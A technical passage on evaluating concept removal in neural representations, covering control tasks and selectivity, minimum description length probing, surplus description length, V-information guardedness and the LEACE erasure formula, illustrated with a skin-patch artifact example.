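They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5. With voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled diagnoses gave an average AUC of about 0.95, and the real diagnoses did no better, so the classifier was mostly recognizing voices. With recordings of people tapping on a screen, the real diagnoses did better than nearly all the shuffled ones, which shows that the classifier had also learned something about the disease. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* reports a more extreme case, a classifier trained only to recognize people from their brain activity. Looking up the diagnosis of each person it named separated depressed from healthy participants perfectly.

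If the engineer puts all of each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, as Chaibub Neto and colleagues also recommend, a random label per patient is as unpredictable on the test set as a random label per image, so the control adds nothing.

**A random label for each camera or hospital**

A probe can still recognize where an image came from when the training and test sets contain different patients. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) splits X-rays so that the two sets share sources but not patients. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) used logistic regression to detect the originating institution from representations of tissue slides, and found the clearest traces in a network designed to represent whole slides.

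The large patches in ISIC come from one group's study of children's moles, so a probe could predict patches by recognizing the hospital. If the probe can also predict random labels assigned to hospitals, it can tell the hospitals apart and may be using this shortcut. With few hospitals, one random assignment isn't enough. Three hospitals allow only eight ways of assigning two labels. Two of these give every image the same label, and another may happen to match where the patches are. The engineer should discard the two that give every image the same label and average the results over the other six.

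### Shuffling within each hospital

A control based on hospitals still doesn't show how much recognizing the hospital would help predict the actual patch labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two controls to solve a similar problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*.

Mehrafarin and Konstas studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. They took the model's internal vector at each point in the reasoning, inserted it into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. Then they trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the vector. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so the probe might have been relying only on position. Splitting the data by question didn't rule this out, because the same positions occurred in both the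 training and test sets.

The first control assigns one random label to each position. The second shuffles the real outcomes among the vectors at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but nothing else about a vector predicts its label.

For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 tasks, the probe had an AUC of 0.836 on the real outcomes, 0.615 with a random label per position, and 0.552 with outcomes shuffled within positions. So the probe could partly tell positions apart, but this helped little in predicting success, and most of its performance came from something else. The weakest result was for Qwen 2.5 7B on questions about causation, where the AUC was only 0.524 on the real outcomes, and selectivity was −0.021 by the first control and 0.042 by the second.

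The engineer can do the same with hospitals. Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 benign images, with patches in 90% of the images from A and 10% of those from B. Assume that the probe can recognize the hospital, and compare an edit that removes the patch signal completely with one that leaves it fully readable. The best possible accuracies are:

| Labels | Only the hospital readable | Patch readable too |
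|---|---|---|
| Real patch labels | 90% | 100% |
| A different label for each hospital | 100% | 100% |
| Patch labels shuffled within each hospital | 90% | 90% |

If the patch signal is gone, a probe can still score 90% on the real labels by recognizing the hospital, which might look like a failed edit. The probe also scores 90% on labels shuffled within hospitals, so selectivity is correctly zero. If the patch is still readable, selectivity is 10 points. The control with one label per hospital instead gives a selectivity of −10 points when the signal is gone and 0 when it is still readable. This ranks the two edits correctly but makes the failed one look successful.

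The control probe should train and test on the same number of images as the real one. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for test questions in a model's training data, warns that otherwise the rate of false alarms depends on the control size the analyst chose.

Shuffling within hospitals fails if one hospital's images all have patches and no other hospital's do. The shuffled labels are then identical to the real ones, so selectivity is zero even for a probe that detects patches perfectly. No relabeling can separate the patch from the hospital, so the engineer needs new images, such as pictures from every hospital with patches pasted in.

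### Why the most selective probe is a poor attacker

All these controls help when an attacker beats the baseline and the engineer wants to know whether it found the patch or something correlated with it. But an engineer who has removed an artifact usually hopes to report that the attacker failed, and these controls don't help interpret a failure.

Choosing a probe by selectivity can favor a worse one. Suppose after the edit a large MLP gets 60% of the patch labels right on new patients and 75% of the random hospital labels, for a selectivity of −15 points. A probe that always answers "no patch" gets about 53.5% on both tasks, if they have the same label frequencies, for a selectivity of zero. Selectivity therefore favors the probe that ignores the representation, even though the MLP has found information that the edit was supposed to remove, or at least something correlated with it.

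Hewitt and Liang would not choose a probe with high selectivity but low accuracy on the real task, since they wanted both to be high. The accuracy requirement works when the property is known to be in the network. After a successful removal, every probe scores near the baseline on the real task, so the requirement can no longer rule out probes that are simply too weak.

Choosing the attacker before the edit doesn't help either. In the earlier toy example, a linear probe and a small MLP both classify the unedited images perfectly. If we add features that identify the hospital, a larger MLP may well memorize hospital labels better than the linear probe, as it did with words on ELMo. The engineer would then choose the linear probe for its selectivity, project out x3, and see the probe's accuracy drop to chance, but the MLP would still detect every patch from the agreement between x1 and x2.

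In one of Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the more selective probe found less information. In predicting which other word in the sentence each word depends on, a bilinear probe (roughly, a linear probe for pairs of words) had a selectivity of 6.6 points and an accuracy of 89.0%, while an MLP with two hidden layers had a selectivity of 1.9 points and an accuracy of 93.9%. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure. The measures that raised selectivity, such as smaller hidden layers and less training data, can likewise prevent a probe from detecting a surviving trace of the patch, which makes the edit look successful.

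In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues trained many probes instead of choosing one, ranging from linear probes to five-layer MLPs, and plotted their accuracy against their capacity to memorize. An engineer could publish the same kind of curve for the edited vectors. If accuracy stays at the baseline for small probes and rises for larger ones, readers can see which probes still detect the artifact after the edit.

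The control score by itself is also useful when an attacker fails. High control accuracy makes a failure more credible, even though it weakens the evidence from a success. If accuracy on the patch falls from 95% to the baseline after the edit while accuracy on hospital labels stays at 80%, the attacker can evidently still learn from the edited vectors. If both scores fall to the baseline, the training may have gone wrong, or the edit may have destroyed much more than the patch signal. Even when control accuracy stays high, a probe may recognize hospitals by a simple linear pattern and miss a patch signal that takes a more complicated form.

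In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test more directly whether an edit destroys too much. They also call this selectivity, but it describes the edit instead of the probe. After using INLP to remove a grammatical property from the language model BERT, they supplied the property's true value as an extra input and retrained the final step. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%, and supplying the tags raised it to 97.3%. Removing the grammatical relations between words lowered accuracy to 7.1%, and supplying them raised it only to 73.8%, so the edit had removed other things as well. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) later reported that models edited with LEACE recovered better than those edited with INLP.

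None of this establishes how weak a patch signal the attacker could have detected. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, show that removing false positives is a separate problem from detecting real signals. They tested whether certain internal values of an image classifier help a probe predict the classifier's mistakes, beyond what its outputs already reveal. With artificial labels constructed so that these values could not help, an MLP comparison still showed a benefit in 308 of 600 tests. This happened because the software kept the version of each probe with the best validation accuracy, while the comparison used log loss. The false positives disappeared when they selected by log loss instead.

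But when Liang and colleagues planted a real signal of about 0.007 bits in two datasets, the corrected comparison missed it in all 20 runs on each. A permutation test, which compares the real internal values with plausible reassignments of them, detected the signal in 11 runs on one dataset and 10 on the other.

An engineer who plants signals of different strengths can report a detection limit along with a failed attack. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) did this for a negative result about neural network training. Its test became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one measured in the real data. The negative result therefore rules out only signals that are at least that strong and of the linear kind that the experiment planted.

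## Minimum description length probing

Hewitt and Liang had to shrink the probe or its training data before accuracy on real tags was clearly higher than accuracy on random ones. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the large probe but scored it by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule to reach 97% accuracy then scores worse than one that reaches it with few examples and a simple rule.

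### Sending labels to someone who has the vectors

Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the vectors of 1,000 skin photographs, but only Alice knows which photographs contain a patch. Half of them do, so sending Bob the labels without using the vectors takes one bit per label. If they share a probe, she can use fewer bits. Information theory provides a code in which each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A label takes 0.15 bits if p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits if p is 0.1. The total number of bits is the probe's log loss, summed over the labels.

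But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the codelength also has to include the bits needed to get it to him. Otherwise, Alice could train a huge network to memorize all 1,000 labels, and sending the labels would take almost no bits. Voita and Titov describe the probe's part of the codelength as the effort behind its accuracy, and they measured it in two ways.

### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice first sends the probe's weights and then the labels. She and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, instead of a single setting of the weights. The codelength is

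L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

θ stands for the probe's weights, xᵢ for the vector of image i, and yᵢ for its label. The probe with weights θ gives that label the probability p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), and the sum runs over all n images. E_β is the average over weights drawn from β, so the second term is the expected log loss. KL(β ‖ α), the average of log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ) over the same draws, measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior.

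A weight that stays at its prior takes no bits to send. A weight that can vary a lot without harming the predictions takes few, because Alice can send it at low precision. Training minimizes the total number of bits, so it makes the probe more complicated only when this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights. Voita and Titov's prior also favors pruning whole units, so they could see how large a probe each task needed.

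This penalty is severe with only 1,000 labels. Sending the raw labels takes 1,000 bits, and an MLP with one hidden layer of 100 units has 51,401 parameters. If each parameter takes more than 0.02 bits on average, Alice would do better to send the raw labels without the probe.

### The online code

With the online code, Alice sends Bob the labels without ever sending the probe's weights. They agree on a probe family, a training algorithm and a random seed, and divide the examples into blocks. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a probe. She and Bob then each train a probe on that block, and get the same probe because they use the same data and seed. Alice uses it to send the labels of the second block. They then train a new probe on both blocks, use it for the third, and continue until Bob has every label.

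L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(block i+1)

K is the number of possible labels, and the S blocks end at examples t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Training the probe on the first tᵢ examples gives the weights θᵢ. The probability of block i+1 is the product of the probabilities that the probe with these weights gives to the correct labels of examples tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. The sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1.

Every label is new to the probe when Alice sends it, so memorizing earlier labels helps only if they carry over to later examples. A regularity starts saving bits once the probe has learned it, which happens early if a few examples are enough but only in the last blocks if it takes thousands.

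### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using about 950,000 training words and an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. In each cell below, the first number is for the real tags and the second is for the random control tags.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) | Variational code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
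| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

On layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real tags and the random control tags differ by less than six points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits. Layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every sentence, and the probe is more accurate on the control tags there. Those tags still take almost twice as many bits as the real ones.

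The probe for the real tags was also smaller after pruning. On layer 1, training with the variational code left 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the control tags. Codelength also distinguished layers 1 and 2 more reliably than accuracy did. The layer 1 probe was slightly more accurate than the layer 2 probe with one random seed and slightly less accurate with another, but the codelengths for the two layers were well apart with both seeds.

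The variational and online codes agree closely here, which surprised Voita and Titov because Blier and Ollivier had found in 2018 that the variational code compressed image labels far worse. The online code is therefore the safer choice for a skin classifier. It is also easier to use, because the engineer only needs to train an ordinary probe several times.

### The patch detector before and after removal

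This example uses an online code for the labels of 1,000 photographs, half of which have a patch. The blocks end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,000 photographs. The losses below are invented and show bits per label for an MLP probe on the vectors before and after an edit.

| Photographs | Loss before | Bits before | Loss after | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (no probe yet) | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
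| 101–200 | 0.40 | 40 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 0.25 | 50 | 0.98 | 196 |
| 401–800 | 0.15 | 60 | 0.90 | 360 |
| 801–1,000 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.80 | 160 |
| Total | | 270 | | 916 |

Compression is the codelength without the vectors divided by the codelength with them. The edit lowers it from 1,000/270 = 3.7 to 1,000/916 = 1.09. Since 1 means the vectors don't help at all, an engineer might report that the edit removed nearly everything.

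But the last probe has a loss of 0.80 bits. If it is equally confident about every photograph and its confidence matches its accuracy, that accuracy is about 76%. If a head could detect the patch this accurately, the patch could easily affect its diagnoses.

Luck cannot explain the saving of 84 bits either. If the labels were coin flips unrelated to the vectors, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 labels would be equally likely. The probabilities that an online code gives to these sequences add up to one, so at most 2⁹¹⁶ of them can have a codelength of 916 bits or less. The chance of saving at least 84 bits would therefore be at most 2⁻⁸⁴.

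The leak is hard to see in the compression figure partly because compression averages over the early blocks, when the probe has hardly learned anything. With only the first 400 photographs, the engineer would have got 396 bits and a compression of 1.01. More data would raise compression, but only up to a limit. If the loss stayed at 0.80, that limit would be 1/0.80 = 1.25. Even for a probe that is right 90% of the time and equally confident in every prediction, the limit is only 2.1.

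So the loss on each block, especially the last, is more informative than the total. The engineer should also put all of a patient's photographs in the same block, as in an ordinary test split. Because the codelength depends on which photographs come first, the engineer should average over several random orders.

Uneven labels have the opposite effect and inflate compression. Voita and Titov calculate compression by dividing the codelength of a uniform code, which treats all labels as equally likely, by the probe's codelength. If only 10% of the photographs had a patch, a probe that ignored the vectors and always gave a patch a probability of 10% would need 0.47 bits per label. The uniform code would need 1 bit, so the compression would be 2.1. The engineer can avoid this by balancing the labels or by comparing with a code based on the label frequencies.

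### Debiasing that made biases easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used the online code to examine the insides of language models after training that discourages reliance on artifacts. In two of their datasets, SNLI and MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, FEVER, it decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim.

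All three datasets contain artifacts, which the paper calls biases. If every word of the second sentence also appears in the first (overlap), or the second sentence is a subsequence of the first, the label tends to be "implies". Examples with words such as "no" and "never" tend to be labeled as contradictions, or as refuted claims in FEVER.

The debiasing methods train a weak model before or alongside the main one. The weak model learns the artifact because it is small, is trained on little data, or receives only the features that carry the artifact. One method gives less weight to examples that the weak model gets right. Another combines the two models' predictions during training, so that the main model gains little from repeating what the weak one has learned. A third makes the main model less confident on examples that the weak model gets right.

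Mendelson and Belinkov applied these methods to BERT, with five random seeds for each model. They then froze each model and trained a linear probe on its sentence-pair vectors to predict whether the artifact was present. Half of the probing examples had the artifact. The table gives the compression for BERT with random weights, after general pretraining, and after ordinary training on the task, along with the range across the debiased versions.

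| Artifact | Dataset | Random weights | Pretrained | Ordinary training | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | MNLI | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.1–5.8 |
| Subsequence | MNLI | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9–4.7 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 1.4 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 4.4–6.7 |
| Negation words | MNLI | 1.48 | 1.57 | 2.42 | 2.60–2.85 |
| Negation words | SNLI | 1.47 | 2.01 | 3.48 | 4.41–5.24 |
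| Negation words | FEVER | 1.37 | 1.64 | 2.97 | 3.00–3.31 |

Ordinary training made every artifact easier to extract, and debiasing usually made them easier still. The exceptions are two debiasing methods on SNLI, which left overlap and subsequence harder to extract than ordinary training did. On FEVER, some of the increases in extractability are smaller than the variation between seeds.

Debiasing improved predictions on sentence pairs in the challenge set HANS that overlap completely but where the first sentence does not imply the second. The model with ordinary MNLI training got 38.9% of these pairs right, and the debiased models got 53.2% to 75.3%. Models that improved more on such challenge sets also tended to have higher compression in six of seven comparisons, though each comparison covers only six to eight models. Varying a single method gives stronger evidence. When Mendelson and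 Belinkov made it discount easy examples more strongly, compression increased too.

A general improvement in the vectors doesn't seem to explain this. When probed for nine ordinary linguistic properties, such as the tense of the main verb, the debiased models averaged about the same compression as the normally trained model.

The values for random weights look wrong, however. A linear probe was only about 56% to 65% accurate on those vectors, and at 60% an evenly confident probe would have a compression of about 1.03, not 1.4. The probe's losses probably used natural logarithms while the uniform code used base 2, in which case a useless probe would score 1/ln 2 = 1.44, close to every value in that column. The true figures would then be about 0.69 times the published ones, so overlap on MNLI would go from 2.2 to between 2.5 and 3.4. The comparisons within the table would still hold, but an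 engineer shouldn't take an absolute threshold from it.

Because the probe was linear, the experiment also doesn't show whether debiasing added information about the artifacts or only rearranged it into a form that a linear probe can read. Either way, an artifact may be easier to extract from a model that relies on it less. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that this isn't necessarily harmful, since detailed information about negation may help a model generalize.

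### Codelengths longer than the labels

Researchers who remove concepts from representations now use codelength to measure success, taking a longer code to mean better removal. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) used it to evaluate a method that learns a projection to give the vectors of different groups nearly the same distribution. In one experiment, they removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and computed the codelength on 100,000 of them. Sending a yes-or-no label for each without a probe would take 100 kilobits.

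When the projection kept 550 of the 768 dimensions, the codelength was 97.5 kilobits, a compression of 1.03, yet a probe could still predict gender with 94.3% accuracy. The probe may have trained on more biographies than the codelength covered, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two results.

Some reported codes are longer than the raw labels. In a set of about 160,000 training tweets, half in African-American English and half in standard American English, the labels alone take about 160 kilobits. After LEACE, a probe predicted the labels from the vectors with 84.5% accuracy, yet the codelength was 190 kilobits, which would suggest that the vectors didn't help predict the labels at all.

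Confident mistakes can produce such results. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 0.001 takes about 10 bits to encode, so one such error cancels the bits saved on about nine labels that the probe predicts perfectly. A flexible probe can easily fit a small first block exactly and then make many such errors on the next block.

Codelength can then rank two edits in the wrong order. When Saillenfest and Lemberger had the projection keep 25 dimensions of a set of word vectors instead of 50, the probe's accuracy fell from 54.1% to 51.1% (chance is 50%), but the codelength also fell, from 28.3 to 19.3 kilobits. Codelength therefore ranked the second edit as less thorough, even though it left the probe's accuracy closer to chance. Presumably the probe had fewer dimensions in which to overfit, so its mistakes became less confident. An engineer can guard against this by using some of the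 earlier photographs to decide when to stop training or how far to soften the probe's probabilities. A codelength greater than that of the raw labels is a sign of a badly calibrated probe, and should not count as especially thorough removal.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses codelength more narrowly, to test whether a probe can extract a concept from the vectors of Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. It measures codelength with an online code and guards against memorization with a control task, which the probe should fail to compress. It then removes the concept with LEACE to test whether the model depends on it.

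### Whether codelength removes the need to choose a probe

Voita and Titov wrote that codelength makes a search for probe settings unnecessary. They tested ten MLP probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, accuracy was higher for the real tags than for the random ones with only two of the ten probes, while codelength was shorter for the real tags with all ten.

The codelengths themselves were less stable. On layer 1, the online codelength of the real tags varied from 87 to 96 kilobits, but that of the random control tags varied from 477 to 790. Smaller probes needed more bits because they had more trouble memorizing words. A trace of a patch that survives an edit may well resemble the control tags more than the real ones, since the edit has deleted the part that was easy to extract. The codelength of the trace could then depend heavily on the size of the probe.

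None of the ten settings was a linear probe, and the difference between linear and nonlinear probes matters most in tests of removal. The result still depends on the probe family. In the toy example with four clusters, logistic regression's compression stays at about 1 after the projection, however many images it trains on, while a small MLP's could approach 10, the highest value possible with a first block of 10%.

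The length of the variational code also depends on the prior. Suppose training leaves one weight with a normal distribution of mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to encode. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, it takes 11.5 bits. Neither prior is the correct one, and a narrow prior can make the same leak look much harder to extract. The length of the online code similarly depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and the stopping rule.

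*Evaluating representations with readout model switching* reduces the dependence on a single probe family. It runs several probes at once and lets the code switch to whichever does best at each dataset size, for instance from a linear probe on the first hundred examples to an MLP later on. A simpler version averages the probabilities that m probes give to the whole sequence of labels. Its code is at most log₂ m bits longer than that of the best single probe, so trying eight families adds at most three bits. If one of the eight probes gives every binary label probability ½, the code is also at most three bits longer than the raw labels. An engineer still has to decide which families to include.

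Akbari and colleagues test for removal using memorization, which codelength penalizes. They use training accuracy to check whether an MLP with five hidden layers can overfit the edited vectors. If even a flexible probe can't memorize which vectors had the concept, the two groups must overlap closely. The test still depends on the choice of probe. Akbari and colleagues note that some probe can nearly always fit the training data, so the test is meaningful only if the probe's flexibility is reasonable.

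### Surplus description length

Even with a fixed probe and training recipe, the codelength depends on the number of examples. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, showed that this can reverse a comparison between two representations. In their example, the label depends on whether certain bits of the input contain an odd or even number of ones. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, so a probe can use it immediately but never becomes perfect. The other is the raw input, which looks useless until the probe has enough examples to learn the rule, after which the probe is always right. The noisy copy has the shorter codelength on a small dataset, but the raw input has the shorter codelength on a large one.

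The same reversal happened with parts of speech in ELMo. Layer 0 had the shortest codelength of the three layers with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838, about 92,400 compared with 52,600 for layer 1. An engineer who compares two edits on a few hundred photographs could likewise choose one that only makes the probe need more examples to detect the artifact.

Whitney and colleagues proposed fixing the quality of the probe instead of the number of examples. The user sets a tolerance ε, the loss at which a probe counts as having solved the task. Surplus description length (SDL) adds up only the loss above that tolerance:

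SDL(ε) = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

L(i) is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on i examples, and the sum runs over i from 1 to infinity. Once the loss stays below ε, further examples add nothing to the sum, so the result no longer depends on dataset size. A simpler measure, ε sample complexity, is the number of examples the probe needs to reach a loss of ε.

In the patch example, let ε be 0.5 bits, which corresponds to an evenly confident probe with 89% accuracy. Before the edit, only the first 100 labels have a loss above ε, and the surplus is 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits. After the edit, the five blocks contribute 50, 50, 96, 160 and 60 bits, for a total of 416. The loss is still above ε at the end, so the engineer can report only that the SDL is more than 416 bits. This also shows that the dataset is too small, which the engineer could not tell from compression.

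A looser tolerance of 0.85 bits, or about 72% accuracy, gives 15 bits before the edit and 76 after it, and the probe now reaches the tolerance with at most 800 photographs. The two tolerances lead to different conclusions about the same edit because no probe reached 89% accuracy with the available photographs, but one could exceed 72%. The hospital has to decide which accuracy level matters to it, and Whitney and colleagues likewise recommend making the tolerance ε part of a system's specification.

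Whitney and colleagues designed SDL to find good representations, but in a test of removal the best outcome is that the probe never reaches the tolerance, ε. If the edit has removed enough information that no probe could reach ε, the true SDL is infinite, and any finite dataset gives only a lower bound. Such a result shows a limit on what an attacker with the same probe and number of photographs could do, but not what would happen with ten times as many photographs. They also concede that their measures depend on the probe and how it is trained, and suggest combining several training algorithms.

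Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, replace the tolerance with the loss that the probe achieves. Excess description length is the online codelength minus n times the final probe's loss on test data. They designed it to measure how much a language model learns from additional training, but it also works for a probe. They proved that the expected excess is zero for random labels, where nothing carries over from one example to the next. A clearly positive value indicates that the probe has learned something that does carry over.

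If the loss in the last block is used to estimate the test loss, the excess after the patch edit is 916 − 800 = 116 bits, so the measure detects the leak, which was hard to see from a compression of 1.09. But the excess doesn't measure the leak's size. Before the edit, it was 270 − 100 = 170 bits. If a probe could detect the patch perfectly from a representation after the first 100 photographs, the excess would be only 100 bits, less than after the edit, because the probe would have so little left to learn. Donoway and colleagues also show that the excess changes with the training algorithm, and recommend using the same one throughout a comparison.

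## Guardedness against a chosen family of probes

Codelength still depends on the family the probe comes from. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made that dependence part of the definition of information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Ravfogel and colleagues used this definition to define removal in their paper on log-linear guardedness. An edit guards a representation against a family of probes if no probe in the family predicts the artifact better with the edited vectors than without them.

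### Information that a family can use

Let V be a probe family whose members turn a vector into a probability for each label. As before, X is the representation and Z the patch label. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that any member of V can reach:

H_V(Z|X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Z|X)]

Here f(Z|X) is the probability that f gives to the correct label. (Strictly, the minimum is a greatest lower bound, which V may approach without reaching.) The V-entropy H_V(Z) is the lowest loss without the vectors, when a predictor has to give the same probabilities for every image. V-information is the difference:

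I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X)

Suppose half of the photographs have a patch, so H_V(Z) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe has an expected loss of 0.7 bits and the best MLP probe has 0.4, the vectors hold 0.3 bits of V-information for linear probes and 0.6 for MLPs. The definition also covers numerical artifacts, such as the area of the patch. For linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, Xu and colleagues showed that V-information is proportional to R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains.

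V-information refers to the best member of the family and to all the images the network might receive, while the engineer has one trained attacker and a test set. On average, that attacker's loss on new images can't be lower than H_V(Z|X). If V contains every constant predictor, H_V(Z) equals the ordinary entropy H(Z), and

I(Z; X) ≥ I_V(X → Z) ≥ H(Z) − held-out loss

Better training or more data narrows the gap on the right. Only a larger family can narrow the gap on the left.

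### From V-information to guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues say that an edit h ε-guards the representation against Z with respect to V if

I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε

Setting ε to 0.01 bits allows a small leak. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues use a stricter version, in which no member of V may improve on the best constant predictor at all. They also allow losses other than log loss.

Now take two families, V and a larger one U that contains it, and let both include all constant predictors. Without the vectors, both do equally well, because each contains the constant that gives a patch its true frequency. With the vectors, U does at least as well as V, because it can choose any member of V. So

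I_V(X → Z) ≤ I_U(X → Z)

and an edit that ε-guards against U also ε-guards against V. For instance, guarding against all MLPs with 100 hidden units also guards against linear probes, since two hidden units are enough to compute any weighted sum. The constant predictors are essential to the argument. Without them, U might also predict better than V when neither sees the vectors, and its V-information could be smaller.

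Xu and colleagues proved that V-information equals mutual information when V contains every possible function. Mutual information is zero only if X and Z are statistically independent, meaning that the edited vectors have the same distribution with and without a patch. If they are independent, the representation is guarded against every family of probes. This is the precise meaning of the claim that the representation contains no information about the patch.

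Many families don't contain each other, however, and then guarding against one doesn't guarantee guarding against the other. Xu and colleagues tested this on three fairness datasets. They trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one family of neural networks, then tried to recover it with other families. The family used in training usually extracted the least information about the attribute.

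Guardedness also depends on which images it is measured on. No malignant image in ISIC has a patch, so across the whole archive a perfect diagnosis would give 0.095 bits of information about the patch. If the probes in the family can read the diagnosis, an edit that leaves them less than 0.095 bits about the patch across the archive makes a perfect diagnosis impossible. Among benign images alone, the diagnosis gives no information about the patch, so guarding the patch there doesn't conflict with a perfect diagnosis.

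### Equal means stop every linear probe

For linear probes, guardedness has a simple equivalent. Belrose and colleagues proved that the following conditions all hold or all fail together:

- No linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, for any convex loss.
- The average vector is the same for every label.
- Every entry of the vector has zero covariance with the label.

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Log loss, squared error and the hinge loss used in support vector machines are convex functions of the probe's score.

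The conditions on means and covariances are the same because, for a yes-or-no label coded as 1 and 0,

Cov(Xᵢ, Z) = p(1 − p)(mean of Xᵢ with a patch − mean of Xᵢ without one)

where p is the share of images with a patch.

To see why equal means stop a linear probe, let s(x) = w·x + b be its score and L(s, z) its loss when the true label is z. Jensen's inequality holds that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applying it to the images with label z gives

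E[L(s(X), z) | Z = z] ≥ L(E[s(X) | Z = z], z) = L(w·μ_z + b, z)

where μ_z is the average vector for that label. The last step works because s is linear, so the average score is the score of the average vector. If both labels have the same average μ, the right-hand side is the loss from giving every image the constant score w·μ + b. Averaging over the labels shows that the probe does no better than this constant. The argument doesn't depend on how the vectors spread around their averages, which can differ between the groups in any way.

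The proof of the reverse direction uses only log loss. It starts with a constant probe, which ignores the vectors and predicts the label's true frequency for every patch. If any entry of the vector has a nonzero covariance with the label, adding a small weight on that entry, with the same sign as the covariance, lowers the loss. So if no linear probe can improve on the constant probe, every covariance must be zero.

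This theorem shows why the engineer's original edit, which projected out the weight vector v of a linear classifier, can fail. The edit has to remove the difference between the average vectors, and v may point in another direction. Belrose and colleagues give an example with two features. x1 is +1 or −1 at random, regardless of the patch, and x2 is x1 + 1 with a patch and x1 − 1 without one.

| Patch | Original | After projecting out v | After LEACE |
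|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| no | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| yes | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| no | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |

The sign of x2 − x1 shows whether an image has the patch, so v is (−1, 1) divided by its length. But after the engineer projects out v, the patched images average (0.5, 0.5) and the others (−0.5, −0.5), so a new linear probe still beats chance. INLP would need a second round, which would project out the direction (1, 1) and remove what is left of x1 too.

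The difference between the original averages is (0, 2). Projecting out that direction sets x2 to zero and guards against all linear probes in one step. The same mismatch between weights and means may help explain why INLP often needs many rounds. When Belrose and colleagues removed 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 and still left a linear probe above the majority-class baseline.

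### The LEACE formula

Any linear edit that sends the difference between the averages to zero gives linear guardedness. LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. Let μ be the overall average vector, Σ_XX the covariance matrix of its entries, and Σ_XZ the covariances between the entries and the labels. The formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

The formula first centers the vector and multiplies it by W, the pseudoinverse of the square root of Σ_XX. (A pseudoinverse, marked by ⁺, acts as an inverse even if the vectors don't vary in some directions.) Multiplying by W whitens the vectors, meaning that it makes their entries uncorrelated with equal variance. P then projects onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, the directions that correlate with the label after whitening. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original vector.

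For a yes-or-no artifact, this simplifies. If d is the difference between the average vectors with and without a patch, and Σ_XX has an inverse, then

r(x) = x − d · [dᵀΣ_XX⁻¹(x − μ)] / [dᵀΣ_XX⁻¹d]

Each vector moves along d. The distance depends on how strongly its entries, taken together, suggest a patch.

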